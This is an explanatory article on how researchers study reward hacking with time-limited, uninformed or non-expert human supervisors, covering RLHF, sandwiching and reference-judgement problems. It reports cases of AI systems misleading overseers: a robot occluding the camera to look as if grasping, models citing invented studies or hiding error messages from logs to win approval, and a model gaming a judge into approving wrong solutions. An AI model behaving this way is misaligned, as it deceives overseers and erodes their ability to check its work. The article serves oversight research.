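# How reward hacking is studied with human supervisors as stand-ins for future overseers

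## What the experiments stand in for, and the terms they use

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, occurs when an AI system earns a high reward in training without doing what its trainers meant the reward to measure. For many systems, the reward comes directly or indirectly from people, who say which of a model's outputs they prefer. Training then makes the preferred kind of output more common. This works as long as people can tell good work from bad. Researchers want to know what happens when a model produces work its supervisors can't check, such as a program or a medical opinion, but still learns from their approval.

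Researchers worry most about a future system that outclasses its supervisors at everything. No such system exists to experiment on, and even if one did, a high approval rate wouldn't show that the supervision worked. Supervisors might approve 95 of every 100 answers because the answers are right, or because the system has learned what they like to hear. Distinguishing the two requires a trusted judgment of each answer, which nobody can give if the system is beyond everyone's competence.

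The problem appears when someone's judgement is the only way to measure performance. Superhuman skill alone doesn't cause it. Go programs play far better than any person, but anyone can still measure their performance because every game ends with a winner.

Researchers study future oversight on a small scale. They pick a task whose answers they already know, have it judged by people who cannot do so reliably, and compare those judgements with the known answers. A person in this role is a stand-in supervisor, whose limits represent those of a future overseer of a more capable system. The handicap is the limit placed on that person, such as too little time, information, expertise or attention. The reference judgement is the trusted verdict, which may come from an expert, an answer key or a full suite of software tests. The broader goal is scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable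 Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes as supervision that stays reliable even after models reach broadly human-level performance.

### How approval becomes training

The standard way to train a model on people's opinions is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, the model tries something, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that high rewards come more often. This can take hundreds or thousands of hours of attempts, which would be too expensive to have a person score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore replaced the human scorer with a learned substitute.

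Their contractors read a description of a task one or two sentences long. They then watched pairs of clips, each lasting a second or two, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the better clip of each pair. The average choice took them three to five seconds. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If the two clips score s₁ and s₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is

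e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂)

so a lead of one point means a predicted preference of about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The robot or game-player meanwhile practises against the reward model and collects its scores as reward, and fresh clips of the improved behaviour go back to the people for comparison.

The method saves people a lot of time. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the AI company OpenAI's announcement of the method, reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. Making them took one person less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of practice. With this method, people also never see most of what the system does in training. In the published experiments, they gave feedback on less than 1% of it.

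Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, carried the method over to text. People chose the best of four passages, a reward model learned from the choices, and a language model trained against the reward model with a brake attached. For a prompt x and an answer y, the number the model tries to raise is

r(x, y) − β · log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave it. The penalty for an answer that has become ten times as likely is β times the logarithm of ten. This penalty keeps the text coherent and close to the kind of output the reward model has seen in training. A small β or a long training run lets the model move further from the original model to raise its score. Researchers use "optimisation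 pressure" to mean how hard someone has trained or selected a model to score well on a given judgement.

### Three rewards that are easy to confuse

"The reward" in RLHF can mean any of three quantities, and most of the reasoning in this field depends on distinguishing them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give each its own symbol in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. R* is what the trainers actually want, such as a correct answer or a working program. Establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit, which is too expensive at scale. R-human is what human supervisors approve, typically one at a time and in a hurry. R-train is the score used in training, usually from a reward model that imitates R-human. R-train therefore has the weaknesses of R-human, plus others wherever the imitation is poor.

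A made-up example shows how R-train and R-human can rise while R* stays the same. A model answers 100 questions about long stories and gets 60 right. Its supervisors have three minutes per question, which is too little time to read the story, so they approve an answer only if it comes with a quotation from the text. At first the model attaches quotations to half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, so the supervisors approve 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones. A reward model trained on these verdicts will give higher scores to answers with quotations, and a language model trained against it will learto attach a quotation to every answer. The supervisors then approve all 100 answers. R-train and R-human have both gone up, but R* is still 60.

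The supervisors have also become worse at catching wrong answers, though they themselves have not changed. They used to accept 20 of the 40 wrong answers, and now they accept all 40. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that supervisors accept as right, has doubled from 50% to 100%.

By the usual definition, this is reward hacking even though the answers got no worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of the method, counts any case where training yields high predicted reward without correspondingly high true value. Skalse, Howe and colleagues give a stricter, formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Informally, two rewards are hackable if some change of behaviour would raise one and lower the other.

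They illustrate it with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values at one point each. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, it gets 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. That pair of rewards, the owner's and the robot's, is therefore hackable. If the robot earns reward for both the attic and the bedroom, its reward is still incomplete, but it never ranks a worse result above a better one, so the pair is not hackable.

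Safe incomplete rewards of this kind mostly don't exist. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every possible behaviour is considered, including behaviour that involves chance, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all behaviour identically or if one of them is the same for everything. Exceptions exist when the set of behaviours is finite. The theorem shows what could happen, but not whether an actual training run will find the bad trade. Finding that out requires doing a training run and measuring R-train and R* separately.

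A checker's acceptance rate can end up far above the share of answers that are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a model against an automatic checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers. After only 320 sampled responses, the checker's acceptance rate on test questions had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern. Hacks already made up 56.2% of the starting model's answers, so training made an existing behavior more common.

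Researchers usually monitor the reward and the distance from the original model during training. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that both look healthy during reward hacking, since the reward climbs and the distance stays within its limit. The failure becomes visible only when someone runs a separate evaluation against a trusted measure, so a stand-in experiment has to keep its reference judgement outside the training loop.

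### Two early cases

Models were fooling human supervisors before anyone designed experiments to study this. In the 2017 work on learning from clips, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the supervisors to be grasping it. OpenAI reported the case in its announcement as an illustration, without figures for how often it happened.

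The supervisors here lacked information. A flat picture from one camera gives little sense of depth, and training had led the robot to a position that people could not judge correctly without seeing depth. The researchers used a simple fix, adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge distances. They could do this because they were able to work out what was happening and knew what their supervisors were missing.

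The second case is messier and probably more instructive. Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 comparisons from paid labellers. The resulting models mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. The labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of the Reddit cases and 84% of the news cases. They were even fonder of a baseline that simply returned the first three sentences of the text.

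One innocent explanation for the copying is that the instructions asked labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but did not mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers themselves checked 30 summaries from each model for each type of text. The copying model was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, while the original model, before any training on preferences, was accurate on 6 of each.

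However, that doesn't explain why labellers preferred copies to accurate summaries written by people. The researchers read the human-written summaries and thought them accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the company's account of the same work, attributes the preference to haste. Labellers wanted to finish quickly, and picking whichever summary was copied from the source let them work very quickly. They had no time limit, but the incentive to get through the work was enough of a handicap. Quality control also lagged, so by the time the team identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's choices.

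Whether this is reward hacking depends on how we define R*. If R* is accuracy, training was very successful. If R* is a good summary, the model found an easy substitute that its supervisors rewarded more highly, though the evidence for this is the researchers' own reading. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the labellers only 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

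Ziegler and colleagues concluded from this that it is "perilous" to test a model with the same pool of people whose preferences trained it, and later experiments have had to take that warning into account. A high score shows only that the model has fitted those people's judgements, which may be bad.

### Sandwiching

The researchers discovered the problem with the summarisers because they happened to be better judges of summaries than their labellers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed creating this situation deliberately. Researchers would choose a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then try to get the weaker group to supervise the model as well as the stronger group would. Cotra called this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

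The standard illustration is medical advice. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, had learned from more medical research than any one clinician could read, but also from outdated studies, debunked ones, and a great deal of amateur opinion on social media. By default, it might reproduce any of these. The question is whether people with no medical training can get such a model to give only appropriate advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical text. Bowman and colleagues suggest that they might ask the same question in many ways and accept only answers that the model gives consistently and backs with consistent, reasonable-sounding evidence. This would catch some errors, but a widely repeated myth might well get through.

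The experiments involve experts, non-experts and a model. The experts have the skill and knowledge to judge the work, and they try in good faith to do so. The non-experts are equally well-meaning and understand what the task is, but lack something crucial for doing it or checking it. The model has most of the knowledge it needs but does not reliably use it as its users would want. Bowman and colleagues distinguish capability from alignment. They call a model capable if a modest intervention, such as some further training on good examples, makes it perform well. A capable model that still performs badly when simply asked to do the task is misaligned. A model that lacks the knowledge altogether is no use for the experiment, because even clever supervision could not elicit it.

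The experiments have two nested loops, which Bowman and colleagues added to Cotra's outline. In the inner loop, non-experts try to align the model by repeatedly prompting, questioning and perhaps retraining it until they are convinced that it performs well. Experts then examine its behaviour and compare it with that of a model aligned under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers use the experts' findings to revise the method of supervision, and non-experts repeat the inner loop. Finally, the researchers judge whether any method of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often such methods fail and how harmful the failures are likely to be.

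The outer loop is used only during research, and a future overseer will have just the inner loop, with no expert at the end to say that the conviction was misplaced. The aim is therefore a method that gets the inner loop right at the first attempt, on many tasks and with increasingly capable models. For the same reason, the experts' knowledge has to stay out of the inner loop entirely. If a doctor's hint gets into the instructions for the non-experts, the experiment measures how well they do with help that a future overseer will not have.

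Few studies do all of this. Bowman and colleagues relaxed their own design in their first trial, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. Participants could talk to the model but could not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. An answer key is inexpensive and settles disagreements about which answers are correct, but it cannot show how much better a model might have done under expert supervision, which makes "satisfactory" harder to define.

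Sandwiching usually tests an oversight aid, a procedure meant to help a weak supervisor judge better, such as a debate between two models or a chat with one. The same setup of weak judges and known answers can also be used to study reward hacking itself. Wen and colleagues did this with supervisors who had three to ten minutes per item and a model trained with a reward that imitated human approval.

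### Supervisors' mistakes and what training does with them

Finding out whether training made a model exploit its supervisors' mistakes requires comparing the same model before and after training. Suppose supervisors accept 70% of a trained model's wrong answers. They might have accepted the same share before training because the task is too hard for them in the time they have, so the 70% figure alone doesn't establish that the model learned to deceive them.

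A model can learn to exploit supervisors' mistakes if they follow a pattern it can produce at will, and the supervisors' error rate on the untrained model's answers is little help in predicting this. Suppose careless supervisors accept every correct answer and a random 30% of wrong ones, regardless of how the answers read. They make many mistakes, but a model can win more approval from them only by being right more often, so training on their verdicts still pushes it toward correct answers. Now suppose careful supervisors accept only 2% of wrong answers, but always the ones that cite an invented study. If the model ever happens to cite one, training can reinforce the trick until most of its answers are wrong ones that the supervisors accept.

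Something like the second situation occurred in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), where a model was trained on a language model's yes-or-no verdicts about its solutions. The judge was a simulated supervisor, meaning a program or model that takes the place of a person. Training on the verdicts raised accuracy strongly at first, but the researchers continued far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off. Accuracy then collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the model's reasoning became formulaic and detached from the task, because the model had learned to get a "Yes" for wrong solutions. Giving the judge the true answers to 10% of the questions prevented the collapse, and so did giving it 1%, so the remedy requires few known answers.

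Results with automatic judges don't transfer directly to people. In RLHF, the model gets its reward from R-train, the reward model, and never observes R-human. Wen and colleagues argue that it can therefore mislead people only by learning a trick that works on the reward model and happens to work on people too. This makes people harder to fool than the reward model, but fooling them is more harmful, because a trick that works only on the reward model fails once a person reads the output and rejects it.

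## Choosing the task and limiting the supervisors

Few tasks suit a stand-in experiment. Bowman and colleagues had to show that careful participants did badly on their own, and that the same people could do much better with a model's help. They also needed a trustworthy judgement to compare the results against.

A task is unsuitable if supervisors can do the work themselves, because a model then gains little by misleading them. It is also unsuitable if the model lacks the necessary knowledge, which no supervision can elicit, or if the model is too good at the task. If a model answers 49 of 50 questions correctly, supervisors who approve everything will appear highly accurate, and researchers will have only one wrong answer from which to estimate the false positive rate.

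Researchers can control the share of wrong answers through their choice of questions. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave each participant four questions, exactly three of which the model had answered correctly when asked directly beforehand. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Some studies of debate include a comparison in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time. The even split is good for the statistics, but it makes always agreeing with the adviser no better than tossing a coin. Future systems will probably be right far more often, so researchers also need to study the temptation to agree with them, which the even split removes.

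Bowman and colleagues mention another problem, which affects most of this research. Multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so a language model has in effect had some supervised practice at them. Oversight will matter most on tasks unlike anything in the training data, where answer keys are hardest to obtain.

### The usual tasks, and how far models have outgrown them

QuALITY is a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Any college-educated reader of English can answer them after reading the whole story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, so a shorter time limit is enough to make a competent person unreliable. MMLU consists largely of questions from practice tests for school, university and professional exams, and many of the questions need specialist knowledge. APPS is a collection of programming problems with test cases. The reference judgement comes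 from running a program on all the tests, while a supervisor has to read the code and perhaps try a few inputs.

In 2022 these tasks were about the right difficulty. Bowman and colleagues' model scored 67% on QuALITY at best, when it made 20 attempts at reasoning per question and a second model picked the best one. *PEEK* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work with long texts, reports that even small models now exceed 70%. It attributes this to the stories averaging only about 5,600 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a model can take in the whole text at once. Other reading tests use much longer texts. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) used QuALITY passages of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens alongside another set of documents averaging 184,000.

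The clearest sign that MMLU and APPS may now be too easy is how well models do on much harder material. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six sets of physics questions, some of them written by researchers to be as difficult as possible. Once errors in the questions and grading were corrected, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 79% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam and 87% on a set about condensed matter theory. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used 50 unpublished research calculations, which would typically take a world expert up to about a day each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, and many of these required it to write and run its own numerical programs. Such a model would probably have little trouble with practice exams or self-contained programming exercises.

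The supervisors read no faster than they did in 2022, so a researcher can keep using QuALITY with a small or old model that still makes plenty of mistakes. But the experiment then shows how weak models affect hurried people. Using a current model requires harder questions, for which trustworthy reference answers are much harder to find.

### When the reference judgement is wrong

Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they checked with the experts who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and each time Astra's answer matched the corrected one. The contributors were specialists solving problems they had chosen, often adapted from calculations in their own papers, so it would be difficult to find people better qualified to write the reference solutions.

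Ansari and colleagues found the same trouble on a larger scale. Physicists examined 152 apparent model failures on three sets of questions drawn from public sources. They blamed the question, the reference solution or the grading in 148 cases (97%) and the model in four. Some of the faults were trivial. For example, one automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key gave the same value as √6P/18. The physicists looked only at questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong, so the 97% applies to suspicious cases and is weak evidence of how often the keys are wrong overall.

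A faulty answer key can badly distort a study of misled supervisors. Suppose the key marks 20 of a model's answers wrong, but 10 of these are right. Supervisors correctly accept nine of those 10, and mistakenly accept three of the 10 that are wrong. The researchers will count all 12 acceptances as mistakes and record a false positive rate of 60% (12 of 20), when the true rate is 30% (three of 10).

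This gets worse as models improve. Suppose three of every 100 answers in the key are faulty. If a model gets 40 of those 100 questions wrong, most mismatches with the key will be the model's errors, but if it gets only three wrong, about half will be errors in the key.

Chandra and colleagues looked for errors in the answer key by having experts recheck every problem where the model's answer differed from it. This check misses mistakes that the model and the key share. Such mistakes are a real possibility, because some contributors had used AI tools while solving their problems.

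Unlike physics problems, tasks that call for judgement may have no better reference than an expert's opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals, with four researchers scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

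Baig and colleagues found that preferences researchers had formed on their own agreed with those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% among preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. The final test also requires a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, and it contains 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would match the labels on these pairs 77% of the time, based on scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person whose label they were checking. For 50 of the pairs, a single other researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement on those was 83%.

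A rough calculation shows what 77% means for a reference judgement. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two equally good judges each pick it with probability p, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77

which gives a p of about 0.87. Even on pairs selected for clear preferences, then, a label would be wrong about one time in eight. At the original 53% agreement, p is only about 0.62. Independence is a generous assumption for people from the same small field, who may well share mistakes.

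One reader of *TASTE* commented that the researchers seem to have had only about 10 minutes per proposal. The paper's timetable supports this, with 90 minutes of rating and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals. Wen and colleagues also allowed at most 10 minutes for the supervisors in their study, who were meant to be unreliable. Some of the disagreements among the TASTE researchers arose because one of them had misread the text. More time might have produced better labels, but it wouldn't settle the real disagreements about which techniques work.

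It is sometimes possible to do without a complete reference. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, start from the observation that a specialist can often rule an answer out without knowing the right one. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease and still have no idea what the patient does have. For questions with K possible answers, they assign each question at random to a specialist in one of the answers, who says only whether that answer is correct. Let q be the share of ruled-out answers that the model avoided giving. The model's accuracy is then estimated as

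(K − 1) · q − (K − 2)

If a model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly, a third of its wrong answers will be the ruled-out option. The model therefore avoids that option on 90% of questions, and 3 × 0.9 − 2 recovers its accuracy of 0.7. At this accuracy, the method needs nearly four times as many questions as an ordinary answer key for an equally reliable estimate. It also gives only average accuracy, so researchers wouldn't know which individual answers were wrong. To study misled supervisors, they would have to estimate accuracy separately for the answers that supervisors accepted and those they rejected.

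### Time limits

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes scalable oversight as dealing with tasks on which expertise, cost or time limits human evaluation. Time is the simplest of these limits to impose. In the QuALITY experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants had five minutes from opening a question, after which whatever answer they had selected was submitted. The story stayed on screen, but they weren't expected to finish it. QuALITY's creators had earlier allowed people only 45 seconds with the passage. Even those with strong incentives to answer correctly couldn't do so reliably, which suggests that a quick keyword search isn't enough.

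Limiting supervisors' time is a good stand-in for a future in which AI systems produce more work than anyone has time to read. It's also convenient, because the experimenter can make the limit as strict as necessary, and the same kind of person can serve as a decent reference without it. According to published estimates, careful, untimed readers score about 94% on QuALITY.

This setup is a poor stand-in for work that people couldn't understand however much time they had. Participants asked the model for a quotation and looked it up, or picked an unusual term out of its answer, such as "radium gun", and read the surrounding passage. Once they found the right place, they could understand it. An overseer faced with a proof in unfamiliar mathematics could look up a quoted line just as quickly and still not understand it.

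Time pressure also changes how people use the help they have. On MMLU, which had no time limit, participants restarted the conversation twice per question on average, often to ask about each option in a new conversation and check whether the model contradicted itself. On QuALITY they restarted it only 0.1 times per question, and Bowman and colleagues suspect this was because of the timer. If an oversight aid fails under a five-minute limit, the researcher still has to find out whether the aid was bad or people lacked the time to use it.

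### Withheld information

Supervisors with plenty of time and skill may still be unable to see what happened. An experimenter can create this limit by showing them a summary instead of the source, or a log instead of the computer that produced it. It arose by accident with the robot hand, which only seemed to grasp an object because supervisors saw it through a single camera. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what training does in this situation.

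In Lang and colleagues' model, an AI agent acts and a supervisor sees only some of the results. The supervisor assigns a probability to each thing that might have happened and rates the agent by the probability-weighted average value of those possibilities. Training on these ratings favours the behaviour with the highest apparent value, J_obs, but the trainers want the highest true value, J. J_obs corresponds roughly to R-human, the supervisors' approval, and J to R*, what the trainers actually want.

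In one example, an agent installs software and leaves a log. It first installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package that requires them. Installing only the drivers is worth 1 point, installing both is worth 11, and installing the drivers but failing with CUDA is worth −4. The agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. A CUDA failure hidden this way is worth −5, because the user would rather know about it.

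Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. The supervisor sees the drivers in the log but no mention of CUDA. The agent may have stopped after the drivers, or it may have failed to install CUDA and hidden the error. A trusting supervisor puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10%, and so estimates that this log is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 points, much better than the −4 for a failure the agent admits to.

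In the other example, an agent has installed Python and may also install NumPy, a package for numerical work. Installation again succeeds half the time. Success adds 5 points and failure takes away 1. This time, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and only a failure appears in the log. The agent can also request a detailed report, which proves that the installation worked but clutters the log and loses the user 1 point. If the log doesn't mention NumPy, the suspicious supervisor thinks there is only a 10% chance that the agent installed it.

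| What the agent does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | 0.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 5.7 |
| Stops after Python | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tries NumPy quietly | 2 | −0.25 |
| Tries NumPy with a detailed report | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the CUDA case, training selects the agent that hides its errors, because the supervisor rates it highest, at 5.7, even though its true value is 3. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent wins approval by increasing how much the supervisor overestimates it. They use "deceptive" without implying that the agent intends anything. With these payoffs, training would favour honest logging only if the supervisor were more than 83% sure that silence meant a hidden failure.

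In the NumPy case, training picks the detailed report, although the quiet installation is worth more. This is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to stop the supervisor from underestimating it. Making the supervisor more trusting of silence doesn't necessarily help. If the supervisor is 90% sure that silence means success, doing nothing looks better than any attempt to install NumPy, and the trained agent did nothing in the researchers' simulation.

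Lang and colleagues prove that the trouble always takes at least one of these forms, provided that the same events always produce the same view for the supervisor. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the supervisor overestimates the agent, and E⁻ the average amount of underestimation. By definition,

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

If no agent is both the best and the best-looking, moving from the best agent to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side increases. The right side can increase only if overestimation rises, underestimation falls, or both. When outputs are either right or wrong, E⁺ is the share of all outputs that are wrong but that supervisors accept, so an experimenter can measure it directly.

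If the designers know what the supervisor believes, they can try to correct for it. In four simulated cases where ordinary training went wrong, this correction produced the best behaviour in three. It failed in one of the CUDA cases, where a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was ready to hide errors, so the designers couldn't tell from the ratings what the user thought of hiding them.

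These results all concern simulated supervisors whose beliefs stay fixed. Real people who catch one hidden failure will probably read the next silent log differently, and Lang and colleagues note that the gap disappears for an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the agent behaves. The theory therefore fits a short experiment with new participants better than a long working relationship. It also omits cases where an AI system tells the supervisor directly how things went. In most experiments with language models, the model's own account is much of the evidence supervisors have.

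Withholding information from the human supervisors represents a future overseer whose AI agents act unobserved. More cameras or fuller logs would in principle solve that problem, but they wouldn't help an overseer who already has every log and can't understand them.

### Missing expertise

To study supervisors who can see everything but still can't judge it, researchers usually recruit non-specialists and ask them specialist questions. Recchia and colleagues asked about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two options, and participants were right 55% of the time before consulting the model, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model alone scored 75%.

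It matters that the participants start near chance. If some supervisors know some of the answers, a group can answer those questions itself and defer to the model on the rest. It can then beat both the model and its own unaided score without anyone catching a mistake by the model. Recchia and colleagues argue that this may explain part of the improvement Bowman and colleagues saw on MMLU. This strategy stops working once the model knows everything the supervisors know.

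Using supervisors who lack expertise comes closest to what worries people about very capable systems, but a layperson is still an odd substitute for a future expert. The experts who oversee such systems will know a great deal, but not enough. Like the cardiologist in the work of Yin and colleagues, they will be able to rule some things out, and they will be used to judging technical arguments. A crowdworker judging a question of evidence law has neither advantage. Experiments with laypeople may therefore make oversight look harder than it will be.

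Experiments with known answers may also make oversight look easier than it will be. Lawyers have already settled the questions about evidence law, and the model learned the subject from what people wrote. Participants who probe the model's answers are therefore asking about things that people have explained many times. Someone overseeing a system that has worked out something new won't have that advantage, and it is hard to see how an experiment with known answers could remove it.

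Researchers can't remove a supervisor's lack of knowledge at the end of the session, as they can a time limit. The reference therefore has to come from other people or from an answer key, with the difficulties already described.

### Inattention

A supervisor with the time, information and knowledge to check a machine's work may still not do it, because people often stop checking a machine that is usually right. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to signs that it isn't. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that a heavier mental load makes the bias worse and that it occurs whether people are doing one task or several.

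An experimenter can make supervisors less attentive by giving them more work. Half of the supervisors might only judge outputs while the other half also answer messages, or everyone might work a full shift so that researchers can compare the first hour with the last. Assigning the workload at random matters because if researchers compare careless people with careful ones, the two groups will differ in other ways too.

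Rare errors are probably the most realistic cause of inattention and the most expensive to study. If 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and a supervisor approves everything unread, the supervisor agrees with the reference 99% of the time but has a false positive rate of 100%. At this error rate, an experiment would need 5,000 judgements to include 50 wrong outputs, or more than 400 hours of work at five minutes per judgement. Researchers save money by making errors common, but this also keeps people alert. Participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues met one misleading answer in every four questions, and most finished in about half an hour. They had too little time to get bored and met too many errors to build up trust.

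Inattentive supervisors may also pass the work to another AI system. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which participants reached the right answer even though the model had originally got it wrong. In one, the participant had broken the rules by asking an outside source. There may have been more such cases, since the researchers could count only those that showed up in the conversations or in participants' notes. If the outside source is a chatbot, the judgement recorded as human is a second model's. This ruins an experiment on missing expertise, but it may be one of the more important things to observe in a study of how oversight decays in practice.

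Standard quality control makes inattention particularly hard to study. Recchia and colleagues recruited only people with an approval rate of at least 97% for earlier work on the same platform. They then excluded and replaced anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question or got more than three of the comprehension questions about the instructions wrong. These rules are sensible for testing whether an oversight method can work, since someone who hasn't read the instructions isn't testing the method. But they remove the hurried and careless people whom a study of inattention needs most. A false positive rate measured on those who remain may underestimate the rate in an ordinary workforce.

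A researcher could keep every participant, including those who fail attention checks, and report how often people at each level of attention accepted wrong outputs. That would separate mistakes caused by inattention from mistakes caused by an inability to recognize wrong outputs. The two need different remedies, since a company can help tired reviewers by hiring more people and shortening shifts, but shorter shifts won't do much for alert reviewers who can't recognize a wrong output.

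### Who takes part, and what they earn

Researchers sometimes exclude participants who do too well on the task without help. Bowman and colleagues hired five participants for each of their two tasks and left one out of each task's results. On MMLU, the excluded participant scored 84% without the model's help, while the other four averaged 57%. On QuALITY, the figures were 89% and 49%. Both excluded participants beat the model's best result. The researchers couldn't entirely rule out cheating, but based on their other dealings with the two, they thought it more likely that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

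The reason was that sandwiching requires supervisors who lack something the model can supply, and these two apparently didn't. Nobody will outperform a truly superhuman system, so someone who outperforms the model is an odd stand-in for that system's overseers. A five-minute limit is also a severe handicap for most readers but a mild one for a few.

But the exclusions lowered the unassisted scores. With all five participants included, the average would have been about 63% on MMLU instead of 57%, and about 57% on QuALITY instead of 49%. The higher MMLU average is close to the model's best score of 66%. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that leaving these people out also makes it harder to see cases where the model's assistance doesn't help, which one would expect to find among strong participants. The published comparison is therefore about people who need assistance, and it probably overstates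 the benefit for an unfiltered group.

The timing makes this worse, because participants answered all the assisted questions before the unassisted ones, so the researchers excluded people based on scores from the main experiment. It would be cleaner to set a maximum score in advance and test candidates on separate questions before the experiment.

Payment affects the handicap too. Bowman and colleagues' participants earned at least $20 an hour through the data-labelling company Surge AI, with no bonus for accuracy. They seem to have worked hard anyway, since each sent in several pages of questions and comments. Paying by the hour gives people no reason to rush. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers had a strong incentive to finish quickly, and they rewarded summaries they could check at a glance.

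Recchia and colleagues tested whether a bonus would help. All participants received £18.16, and half of them knew they could earn another £6. The bonus made no significant difference to accuracy or to how far people followed the model. However, the bonus depended on GPT-3.5's accuracy rather than the participants' own. To earn it, a participant had to question the model so well that GPT-3.5, after reading the conversation, became at least 10 percentage points more accurate on 72 other questions. Nobody managed this, though one participant's conversations raised its accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if supervisors were paid for each error they caught.

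Paying supervisors for accuracy means calculating their bonuses from the correct answers, so if they learn their earnings as they go, they also learn which judgements were wrong and can adjust. Bowman and colleagues deliberately showed participants the correct answer after each question to encourage them to try different ways of using the model. This seems to have taught them little, since accuracy with the model's help rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. The effect could be larger in a study of reward hacking, because a supervisor who learns that the same trick has fooled them three times may start to look for it. Future overseers won't have anyone to tell them which judgements were wrong, so it is best to calculate bonuses after the last judgement.

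## Training a model against the supervisors' judgement

In the simplest stand-in experiment, such as the one by Bowman and colleagues, supervisors judge the outputs of a model that never changes. This measures human error but not reward hacking, because the model isn't trained on the supervisors' verdicts and so can't learn to produce more of what they wrongly approve.

Adding numbers to the earlier example of the invented study shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that of every 100 answers a model gives, 49 are right, 50 are plainly wrong, and one is wrong but cites an invented study. Supervisors give the plainly wrong answers a score of 1, the right ones 2, and the one with the invented study 3, because it looks thorough. They accept anything that scores at least 2. Researchers studying this model would find that the supervisors accept one of the 51 wrong answers, a false positive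 rate of 2%, and would probably conclude that the supervisors are good at their job.

Now the researcher draws several answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Answers drawn per question | Average score of the answer kept | Right | Wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.51 | 49% | 1% |
| 8 | 2.07 | 92% | 8% |
| 64 | 2.47 | 53% | 47% |
| 512 | 2.99 | 0.6% | 99.4% |

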